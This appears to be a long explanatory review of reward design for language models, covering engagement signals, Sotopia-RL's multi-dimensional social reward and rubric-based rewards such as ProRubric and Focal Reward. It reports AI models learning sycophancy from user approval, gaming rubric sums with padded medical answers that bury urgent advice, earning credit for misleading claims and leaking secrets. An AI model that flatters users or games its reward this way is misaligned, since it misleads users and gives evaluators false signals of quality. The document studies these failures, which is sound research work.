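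Users often ignore the button when the agent asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over useful questions. They also tend to press it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which teaches the model to flatter. This resembles the problem with hearts, and the researchers compare it to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies between activities such as romantic role play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. A thumbs-up may also express satisfaction with earlier messages more than with the latest one.

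The team used predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation only to help rank candidate replies when choosing examples for the model to imitate. This is milder than reinforcement learning but still a form of best-of-n selection. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, it will favour flattery whenever flattering replies rank higher.

### Engagement and users' interests

Meta tested whether a higher reward led to more engagement. It did not test whether more engagement was good for users, and the paper reports no measure of well-being, loneliness or later regret.

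There is a reasonable case for engagement as a goal, since people tend to return to things they find useful or enjoyable, and annotators following a company's guidelines may not share users' priorities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Repeated use is probably better evidence of success for a chatbot meant as entertainment than for a medical adviser.

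People can also prefer a response that serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The study measured intentions shortly after the chat. Nobody established who was at fault, so in some cases the reassurance may have been deserved. A companion experiment found effects in the same direction using written disputes in which most outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong.

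Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied the same question in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They identified conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or replace their judgement, for instance when Claude supplied a complete script for messages to a partner. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Users chose whether to give a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

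The pattern changed when a conversation showed signs that harm had already occurred. If users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, they often expressed regret, and approval was well below average. If they had come to believe something false, approval remained above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Asking users again later could therefore catch advice they regret, but would be less useful for finding false beliefs.

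Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to select responses did little to change the rate of disempowering ones on prompts designed to elicit them. That is better than user approval alone would suggest, but such a reward would not correct the problem.

A longer-term measure doesn't necessarily solve this. Daily return rates are longer-term than thumbs-up ratings, but they also favoured the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the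 message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

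## Sotopia-RL: training on three social qualities instead of one

When Meta added predicted hearts to its assistant's reward, the assistant became less helpful. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) report a case where extra criteria seemed to help. They trained a small language model to pursue goals in conversation. It scored higher on reaching its goal when the reward also counted its relationship with the other party and what it learned from the conversation.

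### Two characters with private goals

The experiment takes place in Sotopia, a role-playing environment that *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) introduced to test social intelligence. Two language models play characters, each with a profile and a goal that the other cannot see. Each model pursues its own character's goal rather than a user's, so its success may leave the other character worse off.

In one episode, Naomi and Sophia are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, and Naomi wants Sophia to share it. The trained model, playing Naomi, sends a message that sympathises with Sophia, promises to stay close to the fire and suggests sharing the blanket. Yu and colleagues say that this message serves the relationship, knowledge and goal dimensions at once. But the remark about the fire fits their definition of knowledge poorly, because that dimension concerns what a character learns.

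After the conversation, a judge scores each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | Best score means |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | The character reached its goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | It behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | It learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | The relationship improved |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | It gained money or goods |
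| Secret | −10 to 0 | It gave away no secrets |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | It broke no moral rules or laws |

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024), an earlier training method for the same environment, describes the overall score as the mean of the seven scores. Their different ranges act as hidden weights, since a leaked secret can subtract ten points and a ruined relationship at most five.

### Credit for each message

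In a step called behaviour cloning, Yu and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate conversations that GPT-4o had held with itself.

A score for the whole conversation doesn't show which messages earned it. GPT-4o therefore reread each conversation to the end and rated how much each message had contributed to a given dimension, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a large one. The reward for message t is

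r(t) = G · A(t),

where G is the conversation's score and A is the contribution on a scale from 0 to 1. In a conversation that scored 9, a message with a contribution of two thirds gets 6.

The next step puts the dimensions on a common scale and averages them:

s(t, d) = (r(t, d) − min r(k, d)) / (max r(k, d) − min r(k, d))

r(t) = (1/N) · Σ γ(d) · s(t, d)

Here d is the dimension, the minimum and maximum run over messages k, N is the number of dimensions, and γ(d) is its weight. The main version uses goal completion, relationship and knowledge with equal weights. Here is the calculation with invented scores for three separate messages.

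| Naomi's message | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises with Sophia | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Asks how cold it will get | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Suggests sharing the blanket | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |

The agent in training still receives one number per message. The first and last messages earn the same reward because a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. Goal-only training would clearly favour the last.

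The rescaling may also discard information. If the minimum and maximum come from a single conversation, as the formula suggests, any positive G cancels out. The most useful message in a conversation that scored 2 then gets the same reward as the most useful one in a conversation that scored 9.

Finally, a reward model learns to predict these averages from only the conversation up to and including the message. During reinforcement learning, this model scores 16 candidates for each message.

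The method of assigning credit mattered a great deal. These are the results of goal-only training on Sotopia's 14 hard scenarios.

| How messages share the conversation's score | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Every message gets the full score | 5.61 |
| Only the most important message gets it | 6.64 |
| Messages divide it in proportion to their contributions | 6.74 |
| GPT-4o rates each message independently | 7.21 |
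| Behaviour cloning only | 6.76 |

Letting GPT-4o see the whole conversation when it rated messages made an even larger difference. With all three dimensions in the reward, the agent scored 7.81 when GPT-4o saw the whole conversation and 6.69 when it saw only the part before each message. People also rated the messages in 20 conversations, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93.

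Yu and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to assign this credit by rating how critical a message was to the goal, ignoring the message's quality. They point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator. Such a claim would earn credit towards the goal.

### One dimension or three

For the main comparison, the behaviour-cloned model played the other character and GPT-4o was the judge. Each agent was tested on the hard scenarios.

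| Reward | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 3.16 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 3.49 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | 3.60 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 3.61 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | 3.80 |

Yu and colleagues report that training on all three qualities raises goal completion by 7.9% over training on relationship alone, the best single dimension (7.24). The gain over goal-only training is 8.3%. Both gains are smaller on the full set of 90 scenarios, where goal completion is 8.11 with goal-only training, 8.33 with relationship-only training and 8.57 with all three.

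The paper's variations cast doubt on the size of the gain. When the researchers doubled the weight of any one of the three dimensions, the goal score on the hard scenarios fell to between 7.05 and 7.41, about the same as when training on one dimension. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered the score to 6.30, below behaviour cloning, although training on believability alone had produced 6.93. The researchers suggest that believability has little to do with reaching a goal and misdirects the reward model.

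Results probably vary by several tenths of a point between training runs, and 7.81 was probably partly luck. Equal weights could be best, but it would be surprising if a modest change in weights removed nearly the whole benefit. Scores also vary between tests. With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the three-dimension agent scores 7.17 in one of the paper's tables and 7.39 in another.

All four agents trained on a combined reward were worse at keeping secrets than the agents trained on a single dimension with the same method of assigning credit. On the full set, the single-dimension agents scored between −0.03 and −0.06 for keeping secrets, the equal-weight agent scored −0.61, and the three with a doubled weight scored between −0.74 and −1.31. An agent rewarded for both rapport and the exchange of information may confide too much, and nothing in training discouraged this because the reward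 did not cover keeping secrets. The mean of all seven scores still rose because the gains elsewhere were larger.

### Other partners and judges

To check for evaluator overfitting, Yu and colleagues repeated the test with five partners and, separately, five judges. The table shows how much higher the three-dimension agent's goal score was than that of the goal-only agent.

| Model | Lead with it as partner | Lead with it as judge |
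|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned Qwen | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.56 |

All ten differences favour the three-dimension agent, and Yu and colleagues conclude that there was no reward hacking. The result makes it unlikely that the agent merely learned what GPT-4o scores highly. But the lead nearly disappeared with Claude as partner, and the mean of all seven scores fell from 3.43 to 3.24. The judges are also all language models, which Rao and Callison-Burch found tend to make the same mistakes.

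Message length could lead the judges to make the same mistake. The behaviour-cloned agent averaged 37 words per message, the goal-only agent 52 and the three-dimension agent 77. Yu and colleagues take the longer messages as a sign that training had not reduced the agent to short stock replies. But if the judges mistake length for effort or warmth, all five would overrate the agent, and none of Sotopia's seven dimensions would offset this by rewarding brevity.

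### What people saw

Human ratings are a better test. Four in-house annotators rated 28 conversations per agent, with two annotators per conversation, without knowing which training method each agent had used.

| Agent | Judge's goal score | People's goal score | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Trained on the goal | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
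| Trained on all three | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

The judge's scores were 0.60 higher than with goal-only training, while people's scores were only 0.09 higher. The judge's scores were higher than people's for both agents, and the gap grew from 1.41 to 1.92 points. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's nevertheless rose.

These results are compatible. If the judge rated every conversation by one agent 1.4 points too high and every one by another agent 1.9 points too high, both correlations would be perfect, but the judge would exaggerate the second agent's advantage by half a point. The τ-bench study left open whether an artificial rater can overrate some agents more than others, and these figures suggest that it can.

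The correlation of 0.866 therefore supports using the judge to find an agent's better conversations, for example to select training examples, but it is little help in judging whether one agent is better than another. The rise from 0.754 is weak evidence that the judge had become more reliable, because with 28 conversations per agent, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in four.

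The average human scores are evidence about which agent is better, but they are imprecise. If scores for individual conversations have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 1.3 points. The human ratings would then be consistent with no improvement and with the full 0.60-point gain, so Yu and colleagues go too far in saying that the ratings confirm the gain. The growth in overrating is also uncertain, partly because the judge's averages are identical to those from the main test, which had 140 conversations per agent rather than 28.

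*SocialArena* (2026) gives another reason for more human ratings. On 152 samples from a different test of social intelligence, individual people matched the experts' verdict 83.6% of the time, and every language-model judge matched it substantially less often.

### Why three might beat one

Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. The first is that the three dimensions capture complementary aspects of a conversation. Their rewards are only moderately correlated, and a message that builds trust may help the agent reach its goal several turns later, even if GPT-4o gives it a low goal score.

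The single-dimension results only partly fit this. Training on relationship alone raised the goal score as much as training on the goal did, and it raised knowledge by about the same amount. Training on the goal left relationship unchanged at 2.49. The qualities do not seem to have conflicted much, so this is a poor example of the harm from omission that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Much of what the agent learned may have been general conversational skill that it could have learned from any of the three rewards.

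Some of the overlap may also come from the judge. *SocialGym* (2026) used Sotopia's seven dimensions to score players in games with known results. When two players had different results, the judge gave the more successful one a higher overall score in 92.5% of pairs, and a higher average on the six dimensions other than goal completion in 81.0%. More successful players may in fact be better on those six dimensions, but the judge could see who had won, so a halo effect could produce the same pattern.

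The other explanation is that averaging makes the reward model steadier. If three scores measure roughly the same thing with equally large errors, the error variance of their average is (1 + 2ρ)/3 times that of a single score, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. This is one third if the errors are independent and two thirds if ρ is 0.5. The combined rewards in the training data did vary less than the separate ones.

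However, a direct test of the reward models does not support this explanation. When Yu and colleagues used each model for best-of-n sampling from the behaviour-cloned agent, the goal score was 6.85 with the combined reward model, 6.97 with the goal-only one and 7.04 with the knowledge-only one. The combined model may still be harder to exploit during reinforcement learning, which optimises much more strongly than best-of-n sampling. In the training curves, the goal score rose more slowly with the combined reward but held up better in the later stages.

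Averaging three independent ratings of the goal alone could separate the two explanations. If that worked as well as averaging ratings of three different qualities, the benefit would come from less noise. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate contributions to the goal on a ten-point scale instead of a three-point one. The goal score was lower (6.44 compared with 6.74), so finer ratings do not explain the gain, but the experiment did not test averaging.

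### Later tests

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, reran Sotopia-RL from its official code on limited hardware and got a goal score of 6.68 with GPT-4o as partner, compared with the published 7.17. They also object to how it assigns credit to messages, because a judge who knows how a conversation ended may miss messages that opened up good possibilities. Their alternative simulates how the conversation would continue with different subsets of the agent's messages. It credits each message with its average contribution across all the orders in which the messages could be added, called the Shapley value. If a message adds 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 points in the six possible orders of three messages, its credit is 0.9.

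This raised the goal score to 7.18. Five human raters also found the agent's replies more strategic, scoring them 4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for Sotopia-RL. The method still combines goal, relationship and knowledge into one reward, because the training algorithm requires a single number. Here equal weights did worst of the four sets tested, with 6.98, while weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 did best. Feng and colleagues consider the differences small and attribute this to the positive correlation between the dimensions.

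*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built its own version of Sotopia-RL and tested it on the hard scenarios with a new judge and newer partners.

| Partner | Goal score, behaviour cloning | Goal score, Sotopia-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.17 | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.94 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.49 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.11 | 4.34 |

Sotopia-RL helped most when the partner was built on the same small model as the agent, and it hurt performance with the most capable partner. This resembles the overfitting in the LOGIGEN experiment, though the rebuilt version may also differ from the original. SocialRL's own reward has six dimensions, whose weights change during the conversation. It raised the average goal score of all four models tested, but two of them scored lower after training when GPT-5.5 was the partner.

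Neither team trained Sotopia-RL on the goal dimension alone, so they tested the method as a whole and did not repeat the comparison between training on one dimension and on three.

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined all seven scores into one reward, given at the end of a conversation in which a single model played every character. They report better results than Sotopia-RL's, including on qualities outside the reward, such as empathy and willingness to compromise. GPT-5 supplied both the reward and the final scores, and the researchers say reward hacking is a practical problem with their method.

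## Rubric rewards that raise the score and worsen the answer

Sotopia-RL averages scores on the same three dimensions in every conversation. A newer kind of reward adds up marks on criteria, often twenty or thirty, written for one particular request. If a parent asks about a feverish baby, the agent might earn marks for saying when the baby needs urgent care, suggesting fluids and explaining how to take a temperature. A developer learns far more from these marks than from one overall score, but the training algorithm still receives a single number.

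### From a checklist to a reward

A judge reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, give the usual formula for turning these marks into a score:

S = Σ wₖmₖ / W⁺

Here mₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. W⁺ is the sum of the positive weights, which is the most a response can earn.

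Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby has one critical criterion, saying when to seek urgent care, with a weight of 3, and five minor criteria, such as suggesting fluids, with a weight of 1 each. A response that meets all five minor criteria but misses the critical one scores 5/8, while a response that meets the critical criterion and only one minor one scores 4/8. Training would therefore favour the response that leaves out when to seek urgent care.

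The second response would win if the critical criterion had a weight above 4. With 29 minor criteria instead of five, the weight would have to exceed 28. Designers rarely set weights that high. In *Chasing the Tail*, for example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model assign weights from 1 to 3, so three trivial criteria can always make up for one essential one.

Weights do not always have the effect their designers intend. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that some judges that give graded marks separate good answers from bad more widely on some criteria than on others. If a judge gives 9 or 2 for suggesting fluids but 7 or 5 for urgency, fluids will count three and a half times as much as urgency, even with equal weights. Yes-or-no marks avoid this but produce many ties.

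### Higher coverage, less suitable advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured the effects of training a model on such a sum. The researchers trained separate copies of two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for medicine, dialogue, science and writing. The training algorithm compared eight responses to each prompt, as in the LOGIGEN experiment, with a judge's rubric score as the reward. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt in science and 27 to 32 in the other domains.

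The researchers measured the medical results with two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a test of health advice. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training. One example is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different model from the training judge, scored the answers on both.

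Training on the sum raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen steady progress. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. In a repeat run, appropriateness on a sample of 300 prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test prompt reads "My baby has a fever." The trained model's answer was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the clinicians' criteria. Under the first, the agent should avoid wordy referrals that could distract the parent from seeking care. Under the second, it should find out what it needs to know or explain what to do in each likely case. A good first reply might just ask for the baby's age and temperature, but it would meet very few of the criteria in a rubric of thirty.

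The size of the drop in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 8 points instead of 28 with a judge from the same family as the training judge, and 19 points with GPT-5.6-luna. Two judges also compared the answers without seeing any rubric. In medicine, the untrained model won 66% of DeepSeek's comparisons and 94% of GPT-5.6-luna's.

No clinicians rated the trained models' answers, but the researchers checked DeepSeek against existing clinician ratings. Its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its score was lowest on criteria about complex responses (0.45, against 0.57 for physicians), so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its exact size.

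### What the sum pays for

The researchers could predict part of this result before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale. The last column is for ProRubric, their proposed remedy.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
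| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could drop its main recommendation, name one extra item and still score about six points higher. A language model can name an item easily, but choosing the right level of urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not have. If both earn similar rewards, training will mostly lead the model to name more items.

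### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric groups the criteria for a prompt into two to five dimensions, and a dimension earns credit only if the response satisfies all of its criteria. The reward is

R = Σ Wⱼsⱼ / Σ Wⱼ,

where sⱼ is 1 if everything in dimension j holds and 0 otherwise, and Wⱼ is the combined weight of its criteria. A language model does the grouping once, before training. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the dimension whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per paragraph.

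Grouping reduces the reward for meeting isolated criteria and increases the reward for completing a nearly finished dimension. Suppose a dimension has four equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each one independently with probability p. A slight improvement on one criterion then raises the expected reward 4p³ times as much as it would under the sum. That is half as much if p is 0.5, and 2.9 times as much if p is 0.9.

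In the researchers' example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric merges 32 criteria into four dimensions: recognising the emergency (combined weight 59), possible causes (118), expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). To earn credit for the first dimension, a response must advise the patient both to seek urgent care and not to eat or drink beforehand.

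Points from some dimensions can still make up for failing another. A response that fails to recognise the emergency but satisfies the other three dimensions earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. In the example of the feverish baby, no grouping of the criteria puts the response with the critical advice ahead. It can at most tie, at 4/8, if the critical criterion shares a dimension with the one minor criterion that the response meets. If that dimension also contains a second minor criterion, the response fails the whole dimension and gets nothing.

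The edits show the same weakness. Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, about as much as naming an item raises it. One likely reason is that many of the edited answers had already failed the relevant dimension, so their score on it could not fall further.

### How much ProRubric recovers

These are the medical results for the 4B model, each an average of three training runs except for the untrained model.

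| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on suitability | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
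| One overall mark from a judge that reads the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus the criterion on suitability | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| ProRubric, with a moderate penalty for departing from the untrained model | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

ProRubric raises appropriateness by 10.8 points over the sum and also improves coverage. The gain recovers 38% of the appropriateness lost in training, so the model still gives less appropriate answers than it did before training. For the 8B model, appropriateness is 29.5 with the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

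The best evidence that aggregation matters is the row for the same criteria, grouped. The researchers did not reword the criteria and only required all those in a group to be met together. The worst of the three grouped runs scored 31.9, above the best of the three summed runs at 28.4. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria did not help, although it would have raised their share of the total from 13.5% to about 38% if all criteria had started with equal weights. Shorter answers did not help much either, though they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

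A good part of the damage also comes from criteria missing from the rubrics. The training rubrics had no criterion against burying the advice. When the researchers added one requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the sum rose by 8.2 points, almost as much as with grouping. An earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found the same reversal, with rubric-based judges preferring the trained model and judges without a rubric preferring the original. It attributed the reversal to failures that the rubric leaves unspecified. The September results support both explanations, and the two remedies work better together than alone.

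The earlier study also found that weak judges often give credit when a response meets only part of a compound criterion. ProRubric's dimensions are compound criteria, so judges may make the same mistake when scoring them. In the test of edits, partly meeting a criterion earned slightly more under ProRubric than under the sum.

The last row of the table may be the most useful to a developer. Combining ProRubric with a penalty for departing from the untrained model kept nearly half of the gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness. The same penalty did little to help the weighted sum, which scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage.

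Imitation did even better on these two measures. The researchers trained another copy of the model on published example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. Its appropriateness score was 66.3, above the untrained model's, and it matched ProRubric on the detailed HealthBench criteria. The rubric was therefore good enough to select examples, even though training a model to maximise its total score made the answers worse. Some of the gain may reflect the quality of the example answers, and this copy's scores on medical and science exams fell more than the others'.

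All of these tests used a single reply to a single message. In a real consultation, an agent can ask questions before it gives advice. The researchers name longer conversations and studies with people as the next step.

### Dialogue, science and writing

Outside medicine, the researchers used four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how this score changed for the 4B model, and then the blind comparisons with the model trained on the weighted sum.

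| Field | Score before training | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Untrained model preferred (DeepSeek / GPT-5.6-luna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% / 94% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% / 90% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% / 45% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% / 1% |

"Answering worse" fairly describes the medical results, but it fits the others less clearly. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model overall, and most of its lower score came from unnecessary material. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely because DeepSeek rated the extra completeness as worth the length and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The researchers could not explain why results improved in writing.

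One partial explanation for the differences is that medical rubrics often reward a mention, so a model can gain points just by naming something. Science rubrics more often require a derivation, and in 195 of 300 cases naming an item did not change the reward. But the science rubrics still rewarded correct material that nobody had requested, and the model learned to add it. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten dimensions, so the wording of the criteria mattered as well as how they were aggregated.

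ProRubric does worse than the sum when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the research on a question, it scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the sum. But for the 4B model, its average over seven benchmarks was 1.3 points higher than the sum's.

### Moving weight to unmet criteria

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep the sum but change its weights during training. For each prompt they estimate a saturation P between 0 and 1 for every criterion. This is the average mark of the model's current responses on that criterion, with the better responses counting more. The new weight is proportional to

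w(1 − P)²,

apart from a small constant, and the researchers rescale the weights to keep their total the same.

In the example of the feverish baby, suppose P is 0.4 for the critical criterion and 0.9 for each minor one. The critical criterion's share of the total weight then rises from 38% to 96%, and the response that explains when to seek urgent care wins easily. But the method favors criteria that are hard to meet, whether or not they matter. If the model usually gave the critical advice but rarely mentioned room temperature, most of the weight would move to the room temperature criterion. The critical criterion would regain weight only after the model began to omit the critical advice more often.

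Huang and colleagues trained three models and tested each on six benchmarks. These are the averages.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken hard rule vetoes the response | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed weights, better of two versions | 43.5 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, better of two versions | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

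The version of Focal Reward that started from weights chosen by GPT-4o beat both fixed-weight versions in all 18 comparisons. The vetoes and the emphasis on the lowest score did worse than plain sums, although both limit compensation, as ProRubric does. These results don't directly contradict the September study, because none of the six benchmarks uses the clinicians' held-out criteria, and the model trained on a plain sum in that study also improved on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Without the held-out criteria, the results cannot show whether Focal Reward prevents a fall in appropriateness.

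Other researchers have also tried to protect essential criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) separates hard rules, which make a response unacceptable if broken, from principles that a response can satisfy to a degree. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps which criteria depend on others, so that an agent that recommends the wrong drug earns no points for giving the correct dose of it. A person or model must first identify these rules and dependencies, and any essential requirement they miss is left unprotected.

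### Writing better criteria

Zhang and colleagues focus on the criteria rather than their sum. They argue that a reward mainly needs to rank the best responses correctly, since training makes those responses much more common. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the strength of optimisation is 10, the ideal training that Shapira and colleagues analysed gives the best-scoring tenth of responses 63% of the probability and the bottom half less than 1%. Wrongly ranking a response among the best therefore does much more harm than misranking poor ones.

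To help a rubric distinguish between the best responses, Zhang and colleagues take the two highest-scoring responses from a pool, ask a language model how they differ, and use the difference to add or revise a criterion. They then rescore the pool and repeat. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until the new rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The model trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of health comparisons against a stronger version of the same model. Training with rubrics refined on excellent responses from several models raised this to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, but the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. Better rubrics delayed over-optimisation, but performance still declined late in long training runs. The refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 48% of pairs of strong responses, up from 40%,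 with ties counted as errors. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted average to keep the experiment simple and say that it is not the best way to combine criteria.

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat a criterion as too easy if more than two of eight sample responses meet it, and use a language model to split it into narrower ones. They discard criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger one's, remove near-duplicates and give correlated criteria less weight. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, each of the first two gets about 75% of the third's weight. Together they have 60% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weighting, which reduces double counting but does not eliminate it.

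The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked the better of two responses.

| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | Human preferences (PPE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, correlated criteria weighted less | 73.3% | 73.7% |

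The judge did worse with a careless rubric than with none, and on human preferences it did better than with none only when the rubrics had been split and filtered. Shen and colleagues also report that training a model on their rubrics raised its reward by up to 160% and improved its scores on two outside benchmarks.

Their method turns about seven criteria into about twenty, whereas ProRubric turns twenty or thirty into a handful. Narrow criteria help a judge tell two finished answers apart, but in training they could give a model more easy ways to score points without improving its answers, unless the aggregation prevents it.

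*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria by having a language model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. One test question calls for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. An ordinary rubric rewarded listing all the companies, while the criteria written in the five roles rewarded admitting that the task is impractical and proposing a narrower one.

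After training on these rubrics, a small model scored 32.1 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 28.7 for rubrics from a single role and 25.6 before training. The benefit does not come just from having more criteria, since the same model, as a judge on JudgeBench, was right 55.1% of the time with five roles and 45.1% with five rounds of criteria from one role. Fu and colleagues remove only exact duplicates because they see agreement between roles as a sign of importance. Shen and colleagues would treat much of the same overlap as double counting, although both groups add up the results.

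### Do rubrics beat single scores?

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues argue that rubrics are structurally better than single scores for training. A conventional reward model does not record why people preferred a response. If it has learned to score long answers higher, developers may not notice until training has exploited that preference. A rubric states the reasons as criteria that can be checked separately. A feature that no criterion mentions should earn nothing, and developers can see which requirement a response failed. The survey also cites a study in which training on checklists was the only method tested that improved results on every benchmark.

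The argument is strong for diagnosis. The September researchers could find out what their reward favored by editing answers and checking the scores, and they could fix it by regrouping the criteria. A reward model that produces only a number would have been harder to fix.

Separate marks are less useful for training, because the usual method adds them up before the algorithm uses them. The September study compared them with one overall mark from a judge that had read the same checklist. The overall mark did better, by 10.7 points of appropriateness for the 4B model and 18.1 for the 8B model. The checklist was useful as instructions to the judge, but adding up separate marks for its items made the result worse.

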